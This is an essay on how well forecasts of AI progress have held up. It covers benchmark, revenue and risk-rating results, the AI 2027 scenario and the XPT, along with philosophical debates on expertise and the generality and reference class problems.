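The benchmark forecasts were far better than Hypermind's 2021 forecasts. Two were almost exact, one was too high, and two were clearly too low. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might make their models look dangerous. Benchmark scores depend on what companies report as well as what AI can do, so the second group was forecasting both.

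Revenue was a bigger surprise, growing to about 4.8 times its starting level. Forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated figure for OpenAI. But even someone who started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Respondents also greatly overestimated how fast public concern about technology would spread.

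The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, and all three depended on one company's decisions about its own products. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

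Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-Bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Across all seven questions in the table, about 77% of 906 ranges contained the answer. This is close to 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because the ranges concern only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, dozens of the ranges that missed it would have contained it.

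### Forecasts that were too high

A respondent to the AI Digest survey had to give a number for every question. People who make predictions in interviews choose their own subjects, and they may be bolder. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public claims, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of Olympiad gold came true. The Ledger counts these four as missed:

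- Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The Ledger selects what it calls the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five isn't evidence about forecasters in general. It also treats a claim that comes true a few months late the same as one that is a decade out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18, so a listener who took their dates literally would have been wrong repeatedly. If that pattern lasts, listeners can correct for it,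 much as Foster and Hart's method corrects poorly calibrated probabilities.

Scenarios can also overestimate how fast AI will advance. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might advance from 2025 to the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written in February 2026 by two of the scenario's authors, compares its predictions for 2025 with what happened. Measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, so progress that the scenario fits into a year would take about 18 months. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, raised the figure to 75%. Most of the predictions that didn't involve numbers were on schedule.

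The authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, but their figure depends on how they combine the predictions. They got 0.65 by first grouping the predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 0.75, and taking their median gives 0.84. They preferred the method that made their scenario look worse, so it is less likely that they were favouring themselves.

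### What 2026 has settled

Forecasts made in 2025 have mostly turned out too low. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The groups ranked in the same order on the XPT's AI questions. The finding supports Todd's general view, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he says his own numerical forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low.

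LEAP should eventually provide a fuller record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as a response to the lack of systematic work on what experts and the public believe about AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from August to September 2025, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so most did not build AI systems.

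The experts in that survey gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found. This was a year after the survey and before the earliest of the three dates. The experts' 10% forecast allowed for this, but they had put twice as much probability on the 2030s as on the years before 2030, so they had clearly expected a longer wait.

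LEAP's spring 2026 forecast for the length of software tasks that AI can complete also looks too low, since METR's result had almost reached the experts' end-of-year median before the survey closed.

Some of the panel's forecasts will be harder to grade. One question describes several scenarios for the overall speed of AI progress up to 2030, and panellists estimate what percentage of the panel will choose each one in December 2030 as the closest to what happened. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the Institute had reported the answers as probabilities, an error it later corrected. Someone may be almost certain that 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario without giving slow progress a 30% chance. When the question resolves, it will measure how well panellists predicted each other's opinions as much as how well they predicted AI.

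The events of 2026 also change the assessment of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and a guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If these figures are right, the acceleration came five months earlier than in the scenario. The authors describe this result as very unexpected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

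Most of the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 were thus too fast, but it may have been too slow on the process that matters most to its later chapters. The second judgement is much less certain, because METR would not be surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and at the lower end AI's contribution would be small.

People can disagree about whether a forecast came true, even after it seems settled. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with human forecasters on new questions every two weeks. In October 2025, the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in the results and predicted that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026. The Institute announced in July 2026 that several had done so, a few months early. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that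 the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems have matched only their performance at that time. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The prediction was slightly too cautious if it meant matching the superforecasters' performance in 2024, but it is still open if it meant matching how the same people would perform today.

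### How many separate results there are

The number of resolved questions overstates how much evidence they provide. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives the example of asking, separately for each of 15 countries, whether a strain of mpox will reach it. One good judgement about the outbreak may lead to 15 correct answers.

The AI questions in the XPT have the same problem. On each of the four questions, the domain experts gave what happened two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the table, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly language models improved, particularly at mathematics. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

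The truth is somewhere in between, and a standard formula shows how quickly related questions lose their value. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions tell us as much about a forecaster's average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the four AI questions are worth 1.6 independent questions. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the XPT's 38 questions to about eight. Nobody has measured these correlations for the XPT, and those between AI and hydrogen prices are probably close to zero, but those among the AI questions must be substantial. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. More years would help more than extra benchmarks in the same year, because a new year brings a new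 chance to be surprised.

More years of benchmark questions would still leave out much of what people want to know. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews "What 2026 Looks Like", an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario correctly predicted that programs for predicting text would turn into chatbots and then into agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture were mostly wrong. Nardo thinks that people who forecast AI well did so largely by taking straight lines on graphs seriously, even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. There are few such lines in politics, which Nardo expects to increasingly influence what happens with AI.

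## Is an expert someone good, or only someone better than others?

On the XPT's AI questions, the domain experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups expected too little progress. Philosophers disagree about whether an expert must do better than others (a comparative condition), reach some standard of accuracy (a threshold condition), or both. The domain experts have a good claim to expertise if only the comparative condition applies, but a weaker one if they must also meet a threshold.

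### The case for a threshold

Goldman thinks that expertise is largely comparative, but that an expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject. He admits that this threshold is very vague. If nearly everyone is full of false beliefs about a subject, he denies that someone who avoids a few of their errors is an expert. He later gave the example of an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet and has only three beliefs about it, all true. The astronomer knows more about the planet than anyone else, because nobody else knows it exists, but Goldman doubts that three true beliefs are enough to make someone an expert on it.

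Goldman also considers a purely absolute standard, on which anyone who reaches a high enough threshold is an expert, however many other people reach it. Most native speakers of English might then be experts on English. He doesn't choose one standard for all purposes, because he thinks people use the word "expert" differently in different contexts. Grundmann thinks comparison with other people is part of the word's meaning, so not everyone can be an expert at the same task.

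Grundmann's argument for a threshold depends on his view that listeners should defer to an expert once they have identified one. To defer is to adopt the expert's judgement and set aside one's own reasons. *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Einstein almost certainly considered the everyday experiences that make her doubt him, and he reasoned about physics far better than she does. If she adjusts his conclusion to fit those experiences, she will probably count the same evidence twice or give it the wrong weight.

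This argument works only if the expert has responded well to the evidence, so it doesn't cover the best person in a very incompetent group, who may still usually be wrong. Grundmann similarly argues that a philosophy student with a C average does better than one with a D average, but isn't an expert even in comparison with the D student.

### The case for comparison alone

David Coady rejects an absolute threshold for expertise. He defines an expert as someone with "a significantly greater store of accurate information" about a subject than most people (quoted in Alexandra's 2014 review of Coady's book, both titled *What to Believe Now*). He adds that people much better informed than most of their community are experts "whether or not they are well-informed from a God's-eye point of view" (quoted in Croce).

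Croce offers a case that supports Coady. A young woman lives in a closed community whose leader claims to cure the sick with spiritual powers. She has read an introductory medical textbook, which wouldn't make her an expert in a hospital. But she can correct some of her neighbours' false beliefs, and they would do better to listen to her than to their leader. Croce concludes that if the function of experts is to help laypeople, expertise needs no threshold. He doesn't accept Coady's view overall, because he thinks the function of experts is to advance their subject.

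The case is a problem for thresholds that require a large number of true beliefs, as Goldman's does, but not for thresholds that require an expert's answers to be mostly right. The woman learned her medicine from a textbook, so most of her medical beliefs are probably true. She lacks power, because there are so many medical questions she can't answer.

Goldman's first example has less force against Coady's definition because it includes the word "significantly", and avoiding a few common errors doesn't make anyone significantly better informed. The word also means that some subjects may have no experts. Coady thinks morality is too "vast and amorphous" for anyone to be significantly better informed about it than most people. Alexandra objects that history and law are also vast and amorphous, and they surely have experts.

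But a large lead over other people doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone who answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly is well ahead of neighbours who answer 20 correctly, and still gets 60 wrong.

### Experts who believed false theories

The history of science seems to favour defining experts by comparison with other people. Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, points out that Copernicus, Kepler and Newton held many beliefs that physicists now consider false. Watson argues that the truths of physics haven't changed, so if these scientists would miss a fixed threshold for expertise today, they also missed it in their own time.

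According to Eder and Brössel, Watson suggests letting the threshold vary with time. Newton could then pass the threshold for the seventeenth century. But something has to determine how high the threshold is in each period. If it depends on what other people knew at the time, the threshold is still a comparison with them.

Grundmann suggests another solution in *Preemptive Authority*. An expert's reasoning must be highly reliable by a fixed standard, but the expert needs only more evidence than the average person of the time. Grundmann's example is Ptolemy, who placed the earth at the centre of the universe but was an expert in his day by this definition. If he lived now, he would have modern evidence and still be an expert. Newton presumably qualifies in the same way.

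This solution explains why we can admire Ptolemy's expertise without accepting his astronomy. But it makes the threshold less useful to a listener, because someone can reason superbly from poor evidence and be wrong about most of a subject. A forecaster of AI could meet both requirements and still be unreliable about the year 2100, if today's evidence is too thin.

We don't need a threshold of reliability to rule out the phrenologist Gall as an expert, though Grundmann uses him to support one. Gall's readings of character were no better than guesses. Ordinary people who judged character by behaviour probably did better, so comparing his true beliefs with theirs is enough to exclude him.

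The phrenologist is a problem only for comparisons based on something other than whether people's judgments are true. The psychology paper *Who's the Best?* (2014) argues that experts are the best performers, not everyone above a threshold. Because the validity of a judge's answers is usually hard to establish, it recommends an index based on whether the judge distinguishes between different cases and is consistent, which are easier to observe. A careful phrenologist could do very well on both by giving different readings for different skulls and the same reading whenever he examined the same skull again.

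### Better than whom?

A comparative standard also depends on the comparison class, the people we compare the supposed expert with. Eder and Brössel point out that an educated adult can easily know more than most of a population that includes many children. They add that if being better than most people were enough, about 49% of the population would plausibly be experts in many domains.

Fileva similarly objects that anyone who has taken a college chemistry class probably knows more chemistry than most people. She considers requiring experts to be at the 99.99th percentile or higher. That threshold would give every subject about 800,000 experts in a world of eight billion people and one in a town of 10,000, even if nobody understood the subject. Fileva recognises that a high rank may not be enough. Democritus may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, but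 she thinks it doesn't follow that he was an expert on what matter is made of.

Eder and Brössel report Watson's objection that comparative definitions can also exclude too many people. If all the laypeople in a field died, most of the surviving experts would no longer be better than most people, so by such a definition they would lose their expertise without forgetting anything. The same problem arises if members of a forecasting panel are compared only with each other. No more than half of them can beat the panel's median member, however good they all are.

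*Expertise Explained* (Miranda Vilchis, 2025) defends a comparative view by specifying the comparison class each time. A school's fastest runner, Germany's fastest runner and an Olympic champion are experts of different kinds, and the school's champion is still a school-level expert when he races against the Olympian. Newton is an expert in seventeenth-century physics but not in twenty-first-century physics. A defender of the comparative view could answer Watson in the same way, by defining the class as it was before the laypeople died. *On How Expertise Ascriptions Work* (Quast, 2020) argues that whether it is true to call someone an expert depends on the speaker's context and on the standards of whoever assesses the claim.

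Naming the comparison class removes the contradiction of someone being both an expert and not an expert, but it also makes almost everyone an expert compared with some group. In one of Miranda Vilchis's examples, a typical high-school student from Beijing is an expert in Chinese calligraphy compared with people in Europe.

For a listener, the most useful comparison is with the other sources they could consult. Someone who wants a forecast about AI can look up the median on a forecasting platform or extend a trend line, and both are free. The philosophers' comparison classes include only people, not simple rules, but a listener has little reason to consult a person who does worse than a rule. In the XPT, individual participants beat the sample of the public but not the two simple rules. They therefore look like experts compared with the public, but a listener could have done as well by using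 the rules.

### Three times better than chance and usually wrong

Suppose a tournament divides the possible scores on each benchmark into ten ranges, and forecasters name the range they expect. Someone who guesses at random is right 10% of the time, Vera 30%, and her rivals 20%. Vera is three times as accurate as chance and clearly better than her rivals, but she is wrong on seven questions out of ten. Suppose also that extending the recent trend gives the right range 35% of the time.

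| Standard | Share of right answers needed | Does Vera meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | more than 10% | Yes |
| Better than her rivals | more than 20% | Yes |
| Better than the trend rule | more than 35% | No |
| Right more often than wrong | more than 50% | No |
| Worth acting on, if success gains five times what failure costs | more than 17% | Yes |
| Worth acting on, if success gains as much as failure costs | more than 50% | No |

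Chance is the lowest of these thresholds and the easiest to test. On average, Vera would answer six of 20 questions correctly. A guesser would get six or more right about one time in 90, but one of her rivals would about one time in five. Six right answers would therefore be good evidence that Vera does better than chance, but weak evidence that she is better than her rivals. Doing better than chance shows that she knows something, though perhaps only what anyone could learn from a graph of past scores.

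Beating a simple rule is a more demanding threshold, because a forecaster has to add something to the information that everyone already has. How demanding it is depends on the questions. A forecaster who falls short of it, as Vera does, may still know things that the trend doesn't reflect, so combining her answers with the trend might produce a better forecast than either alone.

Being right more often than wrong sounds like the natural minimum, but it depends on how the organiser words the questions. Suppose the organiser turns each of Vera's questions into ten, asking of each range whether the score will fall within it. Vera answers "yes" for the range she expects and "no" for the other nine. When she has chosen the correct range, all ten answers are right. When she hasn't, eight are right. Her truth-ratio is therefore

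0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 80% = 86%

Vera has gone from mostly wrong to mostly right without learning anything. A guesser would get 82%, and someone who answered "no" to every question would get 90%. We therefore can't interpret a threshold of, say, 70% without knowing the form of the questions and how well a person could do on them with no knowledge of the subject.

Whether a forecast is good enough to act on depends on how much is gained by being right and lost by being wrong. Suppose a company gains 5 if it prepares for the right range and loses 1 if it prepares for the wrong one. Following Vera gains it an average of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 per question. Following one of her rivals would gain it 0.2, and guessing would lose it 0.4. Vera's advice is worth taking even though it is usually wrong, but the company would do better using the trend rule, which gains 1.1. If the gain were also 1, following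 Vera would lose 0.4 per question, and the company should ignore her.

This last standard is a poor definition of an expert because it would make Vera an expert for one company and not for another, though her knowledge is the same. Beating the best simple rule on the same questions is a better minimum for forecasters of AI. It doesn't depend on the listener's costs, it adjusts to the difficulty of the questions, and anyone who fails to meet it offers little that a listener couldn't get without them. This standard is partly comparative, but it compares forecasters with a rule whose accuracy doesn't depend on how good other forecasters are.

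Vera can also make her answers safer to believe by stating probabilities. If she gives each range she chooses a 30% chance, a listener who adopts her figure won't be misled, because she is right about 30% of the time. If she gives each one 90%, her average Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.57. Grundmann's warning against deferring to someone who is usually wrong applies only to the second case. For forecasters who state probabilities, a threshold should therefore apply to the accuracy of those probabilities, not to how often the outcome they rate most likely happens.

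### Choosing an adviser and believing one

The comparative and threshold standards serve different purposes. A comparative standard, such as Coady's, suits a listener who has to rely on one of two advisers and needs to know which is better. For example, a government that must set this year's budget for AI safety can't wait until forecasting improves, so it should normally prefer the better of the forecasts it has, even if both are poor.

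If a listener can choose to believe neither of two advisers, they need to know whether the better one is good enough. Suppose one adviser is right on 40% of yes-or-no questions and the other on 30%. The first is better, but a coin toss would be right more often than either. Croce accepts a minimum standard even for what he calls an epistemic authority, someone who helps a particular person learn something. Without one, a reckless person could be an authority for someone even more reckless. He thinks this minimum is probably lower than the one for an expert.

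The more accurate adviser can even be the less useful one. A listener who knows both records and expects them to continue could reverse the second adviser's answers and be right 70% of the time. Reversing answers doesn't work for Vera's questions, because knowing that one range is probably wrong leaves nine others.

The difference between the two standards also affects how to use the 20% and 0.12% estimates of existential catastrophe. Evidence that one group forecasts better than the other would be a reason to prefer its estimate, but it wouldn't show that the estimate is accurate, because both groups could be poor at judging such risks. A government that knew only which group forecasts better should therefore look for policies that would still make sense if that group's estimate were several times too high or too low.

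### Forecasters with a steady bias

Some forecasters are useful even though they are nearly always wrong. Suppose Kofi predicts when AI will reach various milestones, and his dates are always exactly 12 months too early. Lena's dates are 10 months too early half the time and 10 months too late the other half, in no predictable order. Lena is closer on every question, so she is more accurate by any ordinary measure. But a listener who knows both records should ask Kofi, because adding a year to his dates makes them correct.

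On a truth-based account, Kofi isn't an expert on when the milestones will arrive, because all his beliefs about the dates are false. He does have true beliefs about their order and the time between them, so he may be an expert on those. To get the right dates from him, a listener has to know the size of his error. Someone who doesn't know it would do better to ask Lena.

Goldman's 2018 definition might count Kofi as an expert because he can help people. But a clock that is always exactly an hour fast can also help people who know about the error, even though it shows the wrong time. It is simpler to say that a source can be useful without being an expert, as long as the listener can correct it.

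Real biases are harder to correct than Kofi's. The leaders of AI companies have tended to predict dates that were too early, but by widely varying amounts, so no single adjustment fixes them all. The bias can also differ between subjects. Adjusting all the XPT experts' forecasts for the error in their AI forecasts would have made their climate technology forecasts worse.

Biases change over time too. Hypermind's early benchmark forecasts were too low, but the AI Digest's median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified in 2025 was too high, so a listener who raised it to correct for the earlier bias would have made it worse. Forecasters may also correct their own errors. If Kofi began adding a year to his dates, a listener who kept adding another would be a year late every time. Listeners can discover such changes when forecasts resolve every year, but not when the forecasts are about 2100.

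## How narrowly should a forecaster's domain be drawn?

A forecaster's errors can differ from one subject to another, so anyone using the forecaster's record has to decide which forecasts in it belong together.

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem, and they raise it as an objection to reliabilism. In an example from Conee and Feldman (1998), Smith sees a maple tree outside his window and comes to believe that there is one near his house. Light reaches his eyes, his brain responds and he forms the belief. That exact sequence of events happens only once, but reliability is a matter of how often something goes right over many occasions. So we have to say what type of process Smith used before we can ask how reliable it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists perception, vision, and visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon among the possible answers.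 Perception includes glimpses in fog and sounds through a wall, so it probably leads to more mistakes than looking at a tree in good light. Until reliabilists choose one of these types, they can't say whether Smith's belief is justified.

How reliable a piece of reasoning counts as can depend heavily on how we classify it. Comesaña, in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, imagines someone who believes that it is raining and concludes that it is precipitating. Classified as inferring a claim from one that entails it, this reasoning never leads from truth to falsehood, but classified as inferring one belief about the weather from another, it is grouped with much shakier reasoning, such as expecting sun tomorrow because it is sunny today. Very broad and very narrow types don't solve the problem. If the type is "forming a belief", every belief is equally reliable. If the type contains only a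 single belief, it is 100% reliable when that belief is true and 0% reliable when it is false, so every true belief would count as reliable.

Probability theory has a closely related difficulty, the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a particular wooden house near a forest will burn down this year. The rate of fires differs between houses in general, wooden houses, and wooden houses near forests. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates the question of what the probability of a fire really is from the question of which probability the insurer should use. He thinks the first question disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional. On his view, a fire has one probability given that the house is wooden and another given that it is also near a forest, but none apart from any condition. He concedes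 that the second question remains.

A forecaster can be reliable about elections and unreliable about benchmarks, and we needn't ask how reliable they are in general. But a listener still has to decide which of the forecaster's records applies to a new forecast.

### One forecast and its many records

XPT participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters put it at 1% and domain experts at 9%. Imagine a superforecaster, Nadia, who answered 1% in 2022. Her forecast belongs to many types, only some of which the XPT has tested. For the others, the nearest evidence comes from two collections of older forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored political forecasts from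 1988 and 1997. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

| Nadia's 1% as a forecast ... | Existing record | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| by Nadia | Good results in earlier tournaments | The 1% deserves some trust |
| by a superforecaster | Good on short-run questions, but only level with domain experts in the XPT | It deserves some trust, but so does the experts' 9% |
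| by a superforecaster about technology | Too little progress expected in AI, too much in climate technology | It may be wrong in either direction |
| by a superforecaster about AI | An average of 9.7% for four outcomes that happened | It may be too low |
| more than five years ahead | Nothing from the XPT until 2030; good results on some political questions and poorer ones on others | It depends on the subject |
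| of human-level AI | 15 predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, all wrong | A low figure is sensible |
| of something without precedent | Low forecasts of nuclear war, which hasn't happened since 1945, scored best | A low figure is sensible, but 0.01% might be too |

The forecast is also about what the philosopher Bostrom will say, so Nadia could be right about the technology but wrong about how readily he will use the word "AGI".

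*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) traces the problem to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who advised in 1949 using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This rule favours a forecaster's record on AI over their record on technology in general, which includes AI. But the rule doesn't help to choose between their record on AI and their record on forecasts more than five years ahead, because neither class contains the other. The natural solution is to look at forecasts that belong to both. The superforecasters in the XPT will have no resolved forecasts of this kind before 2030.

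Narrow classes also contain less data. Suppose Nadia has given a probability of 5% or less to 200 events, of which six happened. Ten of the 200 concerned AI, and three of those happened. Events she rated this unlikely have therefore happened 3% of the time overall (95% confidence interval about 1% to 6%) and 30% of the time on AI (about 7% to 65%). The overall rate is much more precise, but 190 of the 200 events behind it concerned other subjects.

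A listener can also combine the two instead of choosing between them. On the 190 questions that weren't about AI, Nadia's low forecasts came true 1.6% of the time. If we treat this as equivalent to *k* extra forecasts about AI, the combined estimate is

(3 + 0.016*k*) / (10 + *k*)

This is 16% when *k* is 10 and 4.4% when *k* is 90. The right value of *k* depends on how similar other questions are to questions about AI. With records from many forecasters, a statistician could estimate *k* by measuring how much people's accuracy differs between subjects. But this requires resolved questions of each kind, so we can't yet use this method to estimate how much a short-run record is worth for forecasts of AGI.

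### Is there a correct type?

To solve the generality problem, Comesaña proposes that the relevant type of process is always forming the particular belief on the basis of the particular evidence the person used. Like Tang, he requires that the person have no larger body of evidence that would change the verdict. He thinks reliabilists may use the idea of basing a belief on evidence because evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence, already need it.

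This is useful advice for a listener, who should ask what Nadia's 1% is based on. If she relied only on past failures to predict AGI, although she also knew how far the Minerva model had just raised the record on the MATH benchmark, her figure may be too low because she ignored that evidence. But once we know her evidence, the type is "giving 1% to AGI by 2030 on this evidence", and it has only one outcome. Comesaña considers counting hypothetical cases as well, but admits that choosing the relevant ones resembles the original problem. He instead asks how probable the belief is given the evidence. He concludes that this probability must mean how strongly the evidence supports the belief, so reliability can't explain justification without a prior notion of evidential support.

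For the 1%, this brings back the original dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. The theory takes as given what the evidence supports, but that is what these people disagree about. Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that Comesaña's proposal also fails as a general solution.

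James Beebe's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is statistical. It starts with all the beliefs that a person forms by the same mental procedure. If this class can be divided into parts that differ in how often their beliefs are true, it is too broad. The relevant type is the broadest class that contains the belief being judged and can't be divided in this way.

Suppose Nadia's procedure is to find out how often similar events have happened and then adjust for recent news. Her 200 low forecasts are too broad a class, because the ones about AI came true much more often than the rest. Beebe's test therefore gives a good reason to separate the AI forecasts, but not to divide the forecasts by day of the week, which would presumably make no difference.

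It is hard to know when to stop narrowing a domain. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's method either fails to pick out a single type or ends by separating true beliefs from false ones. For example, dividing Nadia's AI forecasts by whether progress turned out faster than she expected would make an enormous difference to her hit rate, but only because it sorts her mistakes from her successes. A practical difficulty, as *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out, is that no finite amount of data can verify a condition that covers every possible division. Even Nadia's ten AI forecasts can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and some of these will separate hits from misses by chance.

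Jack Lyons accepts very narrow types. On his view, Smith's process is something like recognising objects from a certain pattern of light on the retina, in certain lighting, with his attention distributed in a certain way. Psychologists can test people's vision under each of these conditions. The equivalent conditions for Nadia might include how far ahead she is forecasting, how fast the technology is changing and how recent her information is. Nobody has tested superforecasters on enough long-range questions about AI to say how reliable they are under those conditions.

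### Types that depend on people

Other philosophers let the type depend on how people classify processes. On one such theory, people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and they call a belief justified if its process is on the reliable list or closely resembles one that is. In the contextualist version, whether it is true to call a belief justified depends on the speaker's own lists. A political analyst who has relied on superforecasters for years could then truly say that Nadia's 1% is justified, and an AI researcher who remembers how their forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad turned out could truly deny it.

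This may well describe how the analyst and the researcher talk, but a legislator who has to plan for 2030 can't learn from it whom to believe. Nobody has established over many cases whether long-range forecasts of AGI are reliable, so people have to judge them by what they resemble. The analyst thinks they resemble election forecasts, while the researcher thinks they resemble bad forecasts about AI. Resemblance can also mislead. In a well-known example, people reject the beliefs of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, because his power resembles the ones that frauds claim to have.

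Olsson hopes that ordinary categories can settle the question. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in the 1970s that when people name things, they overwhelmingly choose words at a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson later found similar agreement about processes. He showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions, and viewers tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters reached them.

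Most people would say that Smith saw the tree, but it is less clear what they would say about Nadia. If they say that she made a forecast, they group her 1% with tomorrow's weather forecast, which is far more reliable than forecasts of new technology. If they say that she guessed, they dismiss her 1% without looking at her record. Even if they all agreed on how to classify it, their agreement would not show which forecasts are similarly accurate.

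A type's reliability can also change over time. Matthew Frise gives the example of weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago. Benchmark forecasts have improved too, so the record of "forecasts about AI" depends partly on which years we include.

Michael Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so it is no special reason to reject reliabilism. People sometimes justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it through a reliable form of reasoning. Any theory that allows this has to explain why the reliability of one type of reasoning matters rather than the reliability of another. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) responds to Bishop and describes a form of the problem specific to process reliabilism. Matheson also thinks evidentialism avoids it.

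Bishop's argument applies to anyone who relies on a track record, whichever theory is right. A listener who accepts the 1% because superforecasters are reliable has to say what they are reliable at. Even if she took an evidentialist view of Smith's belief about the tree, she would still face this question about Nadia.

Goldman doubts that we always need to specify the type. In his example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can conclude that she has a fairly reliable technique even though he can't describe it in detail. Similarly, we don't need a theory of how superforecasters think to see that they do well on the kind of question they have often answered. But if Geraldine tried a shot from the far end of the court, Henry's observations would tell him little about her chances. Nadia's record likewise tells us little about how well she can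 answer a question about AGI eight years ahead.

None of these replies identifies one correct domain for a forecaster, but a modest version of Beebe's test is still useful. Before looking at the results, a listener can choose a few divisions that seem likely to matter, such as subject and time span, and then separate the records wherever accuracy clearly differs. In the XPT, AI and climate technology would probably count as separate domains, because forecasters erred in opposite directions on them. Superforecasters' record on AI is therefore a reason to think 1% was too low, though four related outcomes don't show by how much.

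### From short-run to long-run questions

For AI risk, the most important division is between questions that resolve in a few years and questions that take decades. One purpose of the XPT was to test whether accuracy on the first kind is related to forecasts on the second. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

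The Institute's results don't show whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions. Testing that would require scoring each participant on both kinds of question, and the long-run scores won't be available for decades. The Institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their opinions about 2100, not with the accuracy of those opinions.

The result still matters to a listener. If the most and least accurate participants hold the same range of views about extinction by 2100, neither group can score better than the other on that question, and seeking out the best short-run forecasters would not change the listener's estimate. But we can't tell from the correlation whether both groups are about right or badly wrong, or who will do better on long-run questions where the accurate forecasters do disagree with the rest.

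The XPT could also have missed a weak relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and imperfect measures of skill make correlations look smaller. If only a fifth of the variation in people's short-run scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to be significant.

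When more questions resolve in 2030, the Institute will be able to compare forecasters' accuracy over the first few years with their accuracy over about eight. This will test whether skill carries over, though only to the medium term. The Institute also wants to know whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on existential risk, but that will again be a comparison of accuracy with opinions.

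*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post, argues that the XPT's long-range forecasts are more like answers to an opinion poll than predictions, because a distant outcome depends on many intermediate events, any of which could go differently. This is a reasonable worry about AI in 2100, but some things change slowly enough for people to forecast decades ahead.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

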